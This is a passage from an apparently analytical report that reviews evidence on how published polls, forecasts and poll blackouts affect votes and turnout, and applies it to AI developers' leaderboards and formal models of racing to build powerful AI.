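Barnfield found opposite effects for a lead in the polls and for growing support. In the 2020 American presidential election, voters who saw polls suggesting that Joe Biden was ahead in their state became less likely to vote for him. In the 2017 British election, voters who saw polls suggesting that Labour was gaining support became more likely to vote Labour. The American result could reflect sympathy for the other side, or a feeling among Biden's weaker supporters that he didn't need their votes.

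The Danish experiment also tested the effect of a change in support. A two-point rise from about 4% attracted voters to the Conservatives. They were still far from first place, so a wish to back the overall winner can't explain the effect. It may be partly that people take a rise as a sign of further gains. *Momentum in the polls raises electoral expectations* (Barnfield, 2023) found that voters expect a party to do better when polls show its support increasing.

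Germany's 2021 election loosely fits this pattern. Unkelbach and colleagues examined each major party separately and found a link between polls and the next day's voting intentions only for the Social Democrats, who had overtaken the Christian Democrats that August for the first time in almost 15 years. This is weaker evidence than the Danish experiment because the same events could have raised the party in the polls and won it new voters directly.

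Voters may respond more to a change in the polls than to a steady lead, because a change is news. By mid-2024, Labour had led the British polls for more than a year and most voters could correctly name the leading party, so they learned nothing from another poll with Labour ahead. The Conversation argued during that campaign that any bandwagon effect was more likely to help Reform UK, a smaller party whose support was rising.

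Farjam's participants followed the most popular option without seeing it rise, which doesn't fit a simple rule that gains attract votes but leads do not. But they probably hadn't known beforehand which option was most popular, so the lead, like a gain, was news to them.

### Why the results conflict

Looking only at totals can miss large movements in both directions. In the Polish study, 22.1% of the trailing parties' initial supporters switched to a leading party, while 14.4% of the leading parties' supporters went the other way. Because the leading parties started with more supporters, more people left them (about 93) than joined them (about 80). Their combined share fell by only 1.3 points, from 64.1% to 62.8%, although 17% of participants had switched. Not all of those switches were related to polls, but bandwagon and underdog effects could cancel out in the same way.

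Asking people whether polls influenced them is an unreliable way to measure the effect. *Why Do People Underestimate Polling Effects?* (2025) used repeated surveys of 1,001 people to compare the influence they reported with the changes in their attitudes. People underestimated the effect when a poll had weakened their existing view, but not when it had strengthened it. This was true of both bandwagon and underdog effects.

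Some studies disagree because they analyze the data differently. Unkelbach and colleagues describe two studies of Germany's 2005 election that used survey data from the same campaign. One found that polls affected which party people chose. The other used a different statistical model, selection of polls and delay between poll and interview, and found effects only on whether people intended to vote and which coalition they expected. When such choices can remove an effect, the effect is probably small or the data are too weak to measure it.

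Many older experiments also relied on small samples of whoever was available, often students, which makes both false positives and missed effects more likely. The effect of polls also varies by setting. Lammers and colleagues cite a study of India, where a ban on publishing polls took effect in different states at different times. Trailing parties did better where polls were available, the reverse of the Brazilian result, but the two cases differ in many ways, including the type of information and how much voters trusted it.

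Reviewers have mostly concluded that polls have modest effects on votes. In *Bandwagon Effect*, Schmitt-Beck (2016) considers it established that bandwagon effects exist, but says they are usually rather weak and depend on specific conditions. Eight years later, an article in The Conversation reported very little evidence that polls make people support the leader. The experiments with positive results support a view closer to Schmitt-Beck's. Polls can move a few percent of votes, though not always toward the leader, and mainly among people without firm opinions who learn something new from them.

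The closest match to such a voter among AI developers' backers is a customer or investor who can't judge the models and relies on other people's choices.

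## How the expected closeness of a vote changes turnout

A poll may affect whether people vote without changing which party they prefer. A developer's position is more like deciding whether to vote than choosing between candidates. The company already wants to win, whatever a leaderboard shows, and has to decide how hard to compete.

### Why a close race should raise effort

Effort is worth most when it is likely to decide the result. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, set out the usual formula, which the political scientists Riker and Ordeshook published in 1968. A person should vote if

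P × B + D > C

where P is the chance that this one vote decides the election, B is what the person gains if their side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing a civic duty, and C is the cost of voting. A poll that shows a close race raises P.

The formula has a well-known problem. Suppose a voter values a win at $1,000, the time it takes to vote at $10, and doing their duty at $5. They should then vote only if P is above 0.5%, but in a national election P is far below that even when the polls are tied. Riker and Ordeshook replied that people may feel their vote could matter in a close race even though the chance is tiny.

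The formula fits developers better than voters because there are so few developers. Here P is the chance that an extra push decides which company is first. If being first is worth $10 billion to a company and the push costs $500 million, the push pays for itself if it raises the company's chance of winning by more than five percentage points. That is plausible when two companies are level, but much less so when one is two years ahead. The counterpart of D is the money a better model earns no matter who is winning. The more a company would gain from the work anyway, the less news about its rivals should matter.

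### Swiss referendums before and after a poll

Close elections usually have higher turnout, but this doesn't show that closeness makes people vote. An important issue may both divide the country evenly and make people want to vote, and campaigns may advertise more when they expect a close result.

*Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using unusually detailed records from Geneva, where about 90% of voters vote by post and the canton counts the ballots that arrive each day. The last national poll before a referendum usually came out 11 days before voting day, when ballots were already arriving, so the researchers could compare daily turnout before and after the poll. They did this for 52 voting days between 2001 and 2019. Where a ballot included several questions, they used the poll on the question voters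 considered most important.

Closeness here means the losing side's share in the poll, which averaged about 38%. A poll one standard deviation closer than average, at roughly 46% to 54%, raised turnout among people who had not yet voted by about 0.4 percentage points on each of the next three voting days, or 1.2 points in total. Only about 3% of eligible voters sent in a ballot on an average day, so the daily increase is noticeable.

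The importance of the issue doesn't explain the result. More important issues should have attracted more voters even before the polls came out, but turnout at that point was no higher for the referendums that later had close polls. Advertising doesn't explain it either. Political advertisements in Geneva's two main newspapers increased only on the third day after a close poll, while turnout had risen by the first day.

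Some of the extra voters might only have voted earlier than planned. The estimates stay above zero until voting day, which suggests that most of these people would not otherwise have voted. But the lasting increase is significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the immediate increase.

The same poll also affected turnout differently depending on how much publicity it received. For 37 Swiss votes up to 2014, Bursztyn and colleagues counted articles about polls in the newspapers read in each of the country's 26 cantons. When a poll was one standard deviation closer than average, turnout was about 0.5 percentage points higher in a canton with one standard deviation more coverage. Extra coverage made little difference when the poll was of average closeness, and was associated with lower turnout when the poll showed a large lead.

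Editors may write more about a poll when their readers already care about the vote. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked separately at newspapers read in one canton but sold mostly in another. Coverage in these papers had a similar effect, though about a quarter smaller. This comparison is the part of the study most relevant to publication, because the referendum and the poll were the same everywhere and only the amount of coverage varied.

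People can also judge how close a vote is without polls, by talking to neighbours, but this works only where the neighbours resemble the country as a whole. Before 1998, when Switzerland had no widely published national polls, a referendum result one standard deviation closer was associated with turnout 1.7 percentage points higher in politically typical municipalities but only 0.7 points higher in untypical ones. Once polls were available, the increases were 2.5 and 2.7 points. Publication seems to have mattered most to people who couldn't otherwise tell how close a vote was.

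Supporters of the trailing side responded more strongly to a close poll. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated each municipality's support for that side from its vote in the previous parliamentary election. At average closeness, turnout was about a quarter of a percentage point higher in a municipality with 20 points more support for the trailing side, and a poll one standard deviation closer doubled that gap to half a point. In their simulations, three referendums, two of them on immigration, would have gone the other way if the polls had shown only average closeness. This is a strong conclusion to draw from small differences between municipalities, but several of these votes were close enough for small differences to decide them.

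### Voting after the result is known

France provides evidence from the other extreme, where the outcome is already known. French citizens in overseas territories vote for president along with the mainland. Until 2005 everyone voted on a Sunday, and because of the time difference, people in the territories to the west were still voting when French television announced its estimate of the result. This was at about 9 am local time in French Polynesia and 2 pm in the territories near the American continent. The estimates were very accurate, and the western territories had only about 1.5% of the electorate, so their votes could almost never change the outcome.

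A reform that took effect in 2005 moved voting in the western territories to Saturday, before the mainland result was known. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compared the change in turnout there with the change in the eastern territories, which had always voted before the result was known.

| Overseas territories | Average turnout in 2002 | Average turnout in 2007 | Change |
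|---|---|---|---|
| Western (knew the result in 2002 but not in 2007) | 46% | 65% | +19 points |
| Eastern (did not know the result in either year) | 55% | 64% | +9 points |

In these rounded figures, turnout rose 10 points more in the western territories than in the eastern ones. Morton and colleagues conclude from their full estimate that knowing the result had reduced turnout by about 11 points. Other versions of the analysis, which add the mainland and elections back to 1981, give estimates from 6 to 18 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

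If something else had made people in the western territories keener to vote after 2005, turnout should also have risen in parliamentary elections, where they choose a local representative and the mainland result doesn't decide the winner. Morton and colleagues found no significant change in these elections. But their main estimate, a rise of 4 points with a standard error of 5, is too imprecise to rule out a large change.

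The study also reports a bandwagon effect. Before the reform, a bigger lead on the mainland went with a bigger lead for the same candidate in the western territories, and afterwards the relationship reversed. This result is much weaker than the one for turnout because it rests on five territories and only four rounds of voting after the reform. The later estimate also implies that the leader lost about four points in the west for each extra point of lead on the mainland, which is hard to believe. Even if the pattern is real, the loser's supporters may have stayed at home rather than switched sides, which can look like a bandwagon effect in the vote totals.

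### American experiments and forecasts

Two large experiments in the United States found that expecting a close race had little or no effect on turnout. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) asked people during the 2010 elections for state governors how close they thought the race was, showed them a poll that made it look either close or not close, and asked again. People changed their beliefs in response, but those who now expected a closer race were no more likely to vote. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections also found little relationship between the polls people received and whether they voted.

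Westwood and colleagues studied forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning, which can make a fairly close race look decided. By their calculations, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote has an 87% chance of winning. They showed one or both of these figures to 4,151 Americans. Those who saw "55%" expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, and those who saw "87%" expected 64.6%. Nearly 9% of the people who saw only a chance of winning appeared to mistake it for a share of the vote.

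To test whether this affects behaviour, the researchers ran a game with 1,171 people. In each of five rounds, players joined one of two teams and saw a forecast of their team's vote share and its chance of winning. They could then pay $1 to vote. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost.

When the forecast moved 20 points away from even odds, to a 70% or 30% chance of winning, voting fell by about 3.4 percentage points. At 40 points away, it fell by 6.9. The effect was about the same whether a player's team was likely to win or lose. Vote share had a similar estimated effect per point (0.13, compared with 0.17 for the chance of winning), but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, perhaps partly because vote share varied only between 40% and 60%.

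Players did not follow the pivotal-voter formula closely. With $4 between winning and losing, someone who cared only about money should have paid to vote only if they had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result. The chance is almost never that high except in very small groups, yet many people paid. In a further test, it made no difference whether the researchers described the group as having around 32 players or around 512. People seem to have judged roughly whether their vote might matter, and the forecast influenced that judgment.

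Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have helped Donald Trump win in 2016, when published estimates of Hillary Clinton's chances ranged from 70% to 99% and she lost Michigan by 0.2% and Pennsylvania by 0.7%. But the game gives no reason to expect that forecasts keep only the leader's supporters at home, so the argument depends on Clinton's supporters having seen or believed the forecasts more than Trump's did. Some evidence supports this, since the main forecasting websites had left-leaning audiences and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect a comfortable win. This evidence doesn't establish that the forecasts changed the result.

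Forecasts can also influence people far more powerful than a single voter. Westwood and colleagues cite reports that the Obama administration responded weakly to Russian interference in 2016 partly because it was confident that Clinton would win. On election night in 2018, a fault in FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. A betting market's odds of that outcome rose above 50%, and US government bond yields briefly rose. Little else happening then could explain these moves, so investors had probably reacted to the mistaken forecast within minutes.

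### Why the results differ

The French voters knew the election was over, whereas Gerber and colleagues' participants saw one poll about a race that was still undecided. People may respond mainly when they learn that their effort is almost certainly wasted, which would explain why the effect was large in the first case and absent in the second. It wouldn't explain the Swiss result, though, because nobody there knew the outcome either.

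Part of the explanation may be that researchers can't control what people learn outside a field experiment. Gerber and colleagues confirmed that their polls changed people's beliefs, but they did so two weeks before the election, as Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2017) pointed out in an earlier version of the Swiss paper. By voting day, both groups could have seen the same news and reached the same view of the race. Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of their evidence depends on assumptions about how much their polls changed beliefs.

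Swiss voters also already had a ballot at home, and Geneva paid the postage, so someone who read about a close poll in the morning could vote that day. An American who saw a poll in mid-October might have lost interest by November. The Swiss polls also reached everyone at the same time, so people could discuss them and urge each other to vote. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that a strict calculation of P explains their result, because the electorate is so large. They suggest that social pressure or an exaggerated sense of one's own influence may be responsible.

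How people receive the information seems to matter as well. Westwood and colleagues describe experiments in which news of a close race raised turnout when people heard it by telephone but not when it came by postcard, perhaps because many never read the postcards. In *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) criticise earlier experiments for comparing a message about closeness with a message about something else, since one may be more persuasive than the other. They found that messages about closeness do raise turnout.

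Most likely, expected closeness changes turnout by only a percentage point or two for a typical difference between polls, and a single message to an individual is often too weak to produce this effect. A race that is already decided probably has an effect several times larger.

### From voters to developers

Reports that a race is close can make people try harder, and reports that one side is far ahead can make them try less. If AI developers respond the same way, a leaderboard with three companies almost level would encourage racing, and one with a clear leader would discourage it. Some mathematical models of technology races also predict that close rivals take more risks. Contests with public leaderboards test the effect on effort more directly.

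The effect could be much larger or smaller for developers than for voters. Each developer is much more likely than any voter to decide the outcome, which should make developers respond more strongly to news about rivals. But published rankings should matter less to developers that already know how they compare, just as polls mattered less in the Swiss municipalities where people could already judge how close the vote would be.

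A large published lead may also discourage developers less than it discouraged the French voters. An election ends on a known day, and a vote cast after the result is settled achieves nothing. A developer a year behind may still hope the leader makes a mistake, and can earn a lot of money in second place. If trailing developers respond like the trailing side in Switzerland, companies that learn they are only slightly behind would increase their effort the most.

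How a publisher presents the same evidence could matter too. A table of test scores might show two developers a few points apart, while a forecast based on those scores might give one of them an 85% chance of reaching AGI first. Westwood and colleagues' results suggest that people shown the forecast would see the race as much less competitive than people shown the scores. The forecast might reduce effort among developers who believed it, but it could also persuade investors that the race was over and lead them to move their money to the leader.

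The turnout studies also measure only whether people make an effort, not what they give up to make it. They therefore provide no evidence on whether a developer that races harder would do so by cutting safety work.

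## What happens when polls are banned before an election

A poll blackout usually bans publishing polls but not conducting them. Parties, banks and newspapers can keep paying for polls until election day, but the public doesn't see the results.

### What the laws ban

Laws differ in which polls they cover, whom they bind and how they punish offenders. OSCE/ODIHR's *Laws and Regulations Restricting the Publication of Electoral Opinion Polls* (2003), produced by an intergovernmental office that monitors elections, compares 16 countries. At the time, Canada banned only new polls, and only on polling day, so newspapers could still discuss earlier ones. France banned all polls, old and new, on the day before a vote. Singapore banned polls from the calling of the election until voting closed, and offenders faced up to a year in prison. Montenegro's ban applied only to publicly owned media. Albania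 fined the media up to 500,000 lek (about €3,570) and other people up to 2,500 lek (about €18).

Four current laws show the range:

| Country | What the law bans | When |
|---|---|---|
| France | Publishing election polls | The day before each round of voting, and voting day |
| Spain | Publishing election polls | The five days before voting day |
| Italy | Publishing election polls | The last 15 days of the campaign |
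| India | Conducting exit polls or publishing their results | From the start of the first phase of voting until half an hour after the last phase ends |

Descriptions of the French ban put its length at either 24 hours or two days, depending on whether they include voting day. The three European bans applied to the parliamentary elections in France in 2024, Spain in 2023 and Italy in 2022.

India bans exit polls during elections because its larger elections take place in phases, sometimes over several weeks, and people in later phases could otherwise learn how earlier ones had voted. In 1998 the Election Commission tried to ban exit polls on its own authority, but many media organisations ignored the ban the following year, and the Supreme Court ruled that the Commission had exceeded its powers. Parliament then passed a law, in force since February 2010, with a penalty of up to two years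 in prison. For the state elections of April 2026, the ban lasted from 7 am on 9 April until 6:30 pm on 29 April, as Eastern Mirror reported in *Election Commission of India imposes ban on exit polls*.

### How common blackouts are

The 46% figure mentioned earlier, the share of countries with a blackout, is from the most recent worldwide count, by WAPOR and ESOMAR (2023). These two international associations of survey researchers asked 200 experts about the rules in 157 countries. Another 34% of countries had election polls but no blackout, and 15% had no election polls. The associations planned their next survey for 2026.

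Latin America has the most bans and the longest. *Threats to Opinion Polling Around the World* (Frankovic and Jodice, 2024) reports bans in 79% of Latin American countries and 65% of European ones. Half of the Latin American countries have bans of a week or more, while half of the European bans last two or three days. Thirteen countries worldwide have bans of at least two weeks.

The share of countries with a blackout appears to have fallen since 2017, when it was about 60%, but probably more because of which countries researchers added to the later survey than because governments repealed their bans. The later survey covered 24 more countries, and the share with no election polls rose from 5% to 15%. The share with polls and no blackout barely changed, from 32% in WAPOR's *Freedom to Publish Opinion Polls 2017* to 34%. Among countries in both surveys, Frankovic and Jodice found little change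 outside Latin America.

### Evidence on the effects of a ban

A ban on pre-election polls could make it harder for voters to coordinate, a problem Lago, Guinjoan and Bermúdez examine in a 2015 article. Suppose two left-wing candidates each have 20% when a blackout begins, and a right-wing candidate has 35%. One left-wing candidate then rises to 25%. If polls showed this, some of the other's supporters might switch to give the left a better chance. During a blackout they may not know which of the two to support, and the right-wing candidate benefits.

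Voters seem to use information this way when they have it. In *Voting When You Already Know the Results*, Plaza studies Peru's 2026 presidential election, in which a logistical failure left some people voting after results had started to come out. Plaza argues that voters moved toward the strongest candidate close to their own politics rather than toward whoever was leading nationally.

The most direct estimates of a ban's effect come from India's ban on exit polls, as does the earlier result that trailing parties did better where polls were available. Chatterjee and Kamal (2019), in *Voting for the Underdog or Jumping on the Bandwagon*, compared states that vote in several phases with states that vote on a single day, where exit polls come out too late to influence voters. Any effect of the ban should therefore appear only in the states that vote in phases.

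After the ban, the winning candidate's vote share rose by about 2.9 percentage points more in the multi-phase group in state elections, and by 3.5 points more in national elections. Candidates who finished third or lower lost about 2.9 points in state elections and 4.8 in national ones. Chatterjee and Kamal conclude that exit polls had been drawing votes away from front-runners. They found a clear rise in turnout in state elections but no clear change in national ones.

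The estimate for state elections is weak because it depends on a single multi-phase state, Bihar. Bihar's governing alliance won a landslide in 2010, the first election after the ban, and that would have raised winners' shares even without the ban. The estimate is only 0.7 points before the researchers adjust for differences such as population and literacy. Four states with two elections each provide very little data for that adjustment.

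The national comparison covers more states, but its only election after the law took effect was in 2014, when the BJP won the first single-party majority in 30 years. Support for the BJP may have grown by different amounts in the two groups of states for reasons unrelated to exit polls. Chatterjee and Kamal also treat the 2009 election as before the ban, but Patnam, in *Learning from Exit Polls in Sequential Elections*, says a ban was already in force that year.

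Patnam studied the 2004 national election, when the media could still publish exit polls between phases. The study compared people on either side of a boundary between areas that voted in different phases. Later voters were 20% more likely to vote for parties that exit polls had shown making large gains. This can be consistent with the Indian result in favour of trailing parties, because a party can gain ground and still be behind. Patnam argues that people respond to surprises, so a party that leads by as much as everyone expected gets no benefit from an exit poll.

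Both Indian studies concern exit polls, which tell people how others have already voted. A ban on ordinary polls removes weaker information, so its effects may well be smaller. The French reform discussed earlier removed even stronger information. It changed the voting day instead of banning publication, so there was no result to leak.

The Swiss referendum study suggests that polls published before a blackout can keep influencing voters during it. The polls in that study usually came out just before the ten-day embargo that Orr and Levy (2016) report for Switzerland in *Regulating Opinion Polling*, and they still affected turnout. If the last poll before a blackout was wrong, or opinion has moved since, voters don't see a newer one that would correct it.

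An ordinary blackout might have only a small effect on party support. As a rough estimate, at the rate found in the American policy survey (about 0.14 points for each published point), a blackout that hides a three-point rise would leave the rising party about 0.4 points lower than it would otherwise have been. That could decide a very close election, but it would be hard to detect in national results, which usually swing much more from one election to the next.

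Comparing countries with and without blackouts doesn't easily solve the problem, because governments choose whether to impose one. Latin American countries have longer bans than European ones, but they also have different party systems and election rules. A better test would compare similar regions that voted in the same election under bans of different lengths. Without such evidence, researchers infer most of what they know about blackouts from how people react to polls.

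### How polls get out anyway

National bans do not stop foreign media from publishing polls. *El Periòdic d'Andorra*, a newspaper in neighbouring Andorra, has published polls of Spanish voters during Spain's five-day blackout, and anyone in Spain can read them online. French-speaking media in Belgium and Switzerland have published early estimates of French results while people in France were still voting.

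Social media users can then pass on the figures in code. In the 2012 French presidential election, they posted estimates under the name Radio Londres, after the wartime broadcasts to occupied France. A Dutch cheese stood for François Hollande and a Hungarian wine for Nicolas Sarkozy, whose father was Hungarian. The French polling commission had warned that posting exit-poll results before polling stations closed was illegal, but a regulator can hardly prosecute everyone who posts a coded joke. During Italy's 15-day blackout, websites have similarly reported polls as the results of imaginary horse races.

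Even if some polls leak, a ban might still keep them from the voters they would influence most. A poll on an Andorran website reaches fewer people than one on the evening news, and readers may not trust a coded figure from a stranger. The people who look for leaked polls probably follow politics closely, and the evidence on why people follow leaders suggests that those who know less about politics respond more to polls. A leaky ban would also give an advantage to people who know where to find the polls.

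Private polls create a larger inequality because they need no leak. Orr and Levy mention party officials and the journalists they brief as people who would still have the figures during a blackout. A party can use them to decide where to send volunteers in the last week, or leak only the favourable ones. It can also claim to have a private poll that shows it winning, and during a blackout no newspaper can publish an independent poll to contradict it. (AI developers would have a similar advantage if evaluators stopped publishing results, since they would still know how their own models performed.)

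Investors also have reason to pay for polls that the public can't see. On 27 April 2004, after exit polls from the second phase of India's election pointed to a hung parliament, the main Bombay share index fell 213 points, its biggest drop in three years. Anyone who had seen those figures a few hours earlier could have made a lot of money. Patnam contrasts this with 2009, when the index stayed fairly stable until voting ended.

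A ban can prevent sudden market movements during an election, but it makes private information more valuable. In Britain, the media may not publish exit polls before voting ends. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that hedge funds had bought private polls, including exit polls, to trade on the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum. They could buy or sell the pound while other investors were waiting for the result.

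### What courts have decided

In *Thomson Newspapers* (1998), the leading Canadian case, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on publishing new polls in the last three days of a campaign. The government had defended the ban mainly as protection against inaccurate polls that came out too late for anyone to check. The majority found this paternalistic and refused to judge the law by the needs of "the most uninformed and naïve voter". It also thought that making the media publish each poll's methods would be a less restrictive solution. The dissenting judges gave more weight to the difficulty of checking a poll in the last days before a vote. Parliament then limited the ban to polling day.

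France shortened its ban after newspapers defied it. The original 1977 law banned publishing polls in the seven days before each round of voting. During the 1997 election, several newspapers published polls in that period or told readers where to find them on the internet, and the authorities prosecuted them. In 2001 the Cour de cassation, the country's highest court for criminal cases, held that the ban violated freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. A Senate study also noted that journalists could still use polls to shape their reporting while hiding them from readers, and that satellite television and the internet had made the ban hard to enforce. A February 2002 law replaced the seven-day ban with the current, shorter one.

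Colombia's Constitutional Court rejected a 30-day ban in 1993 but accepted one limited to polling day in 1994. The Philippine Supreme Court struck down a 15-day ban in 2001. That same year, Peru's Constitutional Tribunal argued that blackouts create political inequality because some people can still get the information. Orr and Levy consider this the most rigorous version of that argument.

In 2005, by contrast, most of the UN Human Rights Committee accepted a 23-day ban in South Korea as a reasonable way to give voters a limited period of reflection. A journalist fined about US$500 for publishing polls seven days before a vote had argued that bandwagon and underdog effects were speculative and might cancel out, and that the ban divided the public from people with access to polls. One committee member dissented, arguing that polls help the media discuss how voters are responding to candidates'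 positions.

Neither the Canadian nor the UN decision relied on a good measurement of how the ban affected votes. The Canadian judges required the government to show that the benefits justified restricting speech, and found the benefits too uncertain. The UN committee gave more weight to precaution. When the evidence is this weak, the result depends heavily on which side bears the burden of proof.

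Orr and Levy think courts have given too much weight to free speech and too little to the quality of public debate. They argue that constant polling focuses a campaign on who is ahead and crowds out discussion of policy, which would be harmful even if polls changed no votes. They would ban polls on voting intention for the whole campaign but allow polls on issues. Their argument supports a long ban better than one of two or three days, which begins after most of the coverage of who is ahead has appeared. Researchers could test part of the argument by checking whether newspapers write more about policy once a blackout begins.

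European guidance favours short bans. A 1999 Council of Europe recommendation allows restrictions on polls before a vote if they comply with the European Convention on Human Rights. The *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe*, from the Council's Venice Commission, accepts bans on election day and immediately before it but advises against "excessively long" ones. It also discusses a seven-day ban before Cyprus's 2018 presidential election. A UN special rapporteur, quoted by the Carter Center, suggested that governments consider a ban of 24 to 36 hours. Italy's 15-day ban and Spain's five-day ban are both much longer than that.

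### Publishing the methods

The common alternative to a ban is a requirement to publish a poll's methods. Under a law Canada passed in 2000, the first person to publish a poll during an election period, and anyone who repeats it within 24 hours, must name who paid for it and who conducted it. They must also give the dates, the population sampled, the number of people contacted and the margin of error. Kenya passed a similar law in 2012 that applies for the year before an election. In most countries with such a requirement, it comes from the industry's own rules rather than the law.

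This information helps people recognise a bad poll. A party might report a five-point lead from a survey of 300 of its own members, and anyone told who was sampled could see the problem. Disclosure also helps people interpret honest polls. If a poll of 1,000 people puts one candidate on 51% and the other on 49%, the margin of error of about three points means that either could be ahead.

But readers seldom study a methods note, so the benefit depends on journalists explaining it. In the WAPOR and ESOMAR survey, experts rated the quality of media reporting on polls as low in 43% of countries and high in about 23%. Rules for journalists can help. In the early 2000s the BBC told its staff not to lead a programme with the results of a pre-election poll, and to say when the gap between the leading candidates was within the combined margin of error.

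Disclosure can stop voters from believing a misleading poll, but most blackouts address a different problem, which is how voters respond even to accurate polls. An accurate poll published with a full account of its methods may still cause a bandwagon effect or keep people from voting. It may even have more influence, because people have better reason to trust it. A government worried about misleading polls should therefore prefer disclosure, but one worried about the effects of accurate polls would need some kind of ban.

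A blackout is most likely to do what it is meant to do under these conditions:

- The hidden information would have changed what people did. This is more plausible for exit polls from the first phase of an election than for another poll in a race where everyone knows who is ahead.
- Most of the people it would have influenced can't easily get it from abroad, from social media or from insiders.
- Those who still have the information can't use it to gain much at everyone else's expense.
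- The last results published before the ban are accurate, and the ban is short enough that they don't go badly out of date.
- The ban covers leaks and claims about private polls as well as formal publication, and the authorities can enforce it before the vote is over.

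## Mathematical models of races in which rivals learn each other's position

A poll blackout hides the standings in the hope that voters will choose better without them. Several mathematical models test whether developers of a dangerous technology would similarly take more care if they couldn't see how their rivals were doing. The answer depends mainly on how much luck affects who wins and on whether rivals can react to what they see.

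### A race that the best score always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The race has four steps:

- Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
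- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe AI built by a rival is worth 1 − e to the team, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The value of µ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution gains one point. If µ is 10, one point rarely makes up for a lack of capability, but if µ is 0.5, that point outweighs any possible difference in capability between the teams.

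Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium at each of three levels of information. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the team gets s rather than s(1 − e). But the team also causes more disasters in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

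s = µ/(en),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. For two teams with µ and e both at 0.5, s is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster.

With private information, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win and can afford precautions, while a weak team has little chance unless it takes risks. The equilibrium is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

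again with a maximum of 1. For two teams with an enmity of 1, this is x/2, so a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of only 0.2. The most capable team still wins, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak.

With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader's safety then depends on its lead over the second team, ∆:

s = ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1.

A close second pushes the leader to cut safety. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win with any level below 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team and losing only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it would undercut the leader. The leader can prevent this by lowering its safety level to 0.4. The second team would then need a level below 0.2 to win, which would be worth less than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by losing.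 The leader wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of only 0.02, the leader would have to lower its safety level to 0.04, and the chance of disaster would be 96%.

These are the risks of disaster for two teams at three different settings:

| Setting | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
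| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first two rows, every increase in information makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard because the teams would be better off not knowing. The difference between private and public information grows as capability matters more. Under private information, risk is high only when both teams are weak, which is very unlikely when µ is large, but under public information the teams only need to be close in capability. As µ rises from 2 to 10, the risk falls 25-fold under private information but only about fourfold under public information.

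In the last row, public information is safer than private. Under private information, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.33, because its rival might also be strong. If it could see that its rival was 0.3 behind, it would choose 0.6. At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas imply that public information is safer until µ reaches about 1.67.

A developer already knows a lot about its own models, so a leaderboard moves it from private to public information. Complete ignorance, the safest case in the model, isn't realistic for today's developers. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the situation in 2013, when AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The last two columns of the table are therefore the relevant ones for leaderboards, and neither is safer in every case.

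If the model is right, a leaderboard is more dangerous when more teams compete. With e = 1 and µ = 10, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 9.7% to 22%, because someone is more likely to be just behind the leader. Under private information, the same change lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

### When luck also decides the winner

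In the 2013 model, a lead of a thousandth of a point guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argue that research isn't so predictable. They keep most of the model, with two countries as the teams, but make the better score only more likely to win. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first team wins with probability

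exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

The decisiveness parameter, m, sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, all rivals are equally likely to win, and as m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 version.

Decisiveness matters most when two teams know that they are exactly level. If one of them cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is still worth s × e more than losing, and the cut costs ε/2 in extra disasters. These balance at s = 2/(me), which gives the following results for an enmity of 0.9:

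| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety level of two teams that know they are level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
| No luck at all | 100% | 0 |

When luck has enough influence on who wins, even rivals who know they are tied take every precaution, because the small edge they would gain by skipping some isn't worth the added danger.

Rivals that learn they are close may cut back on safety to get ahead, while those that learn they are far apart compete less. When each team knows only its own position, a weak team can't tell how far behind it is and may take risks in a race it had no real chance of winning.

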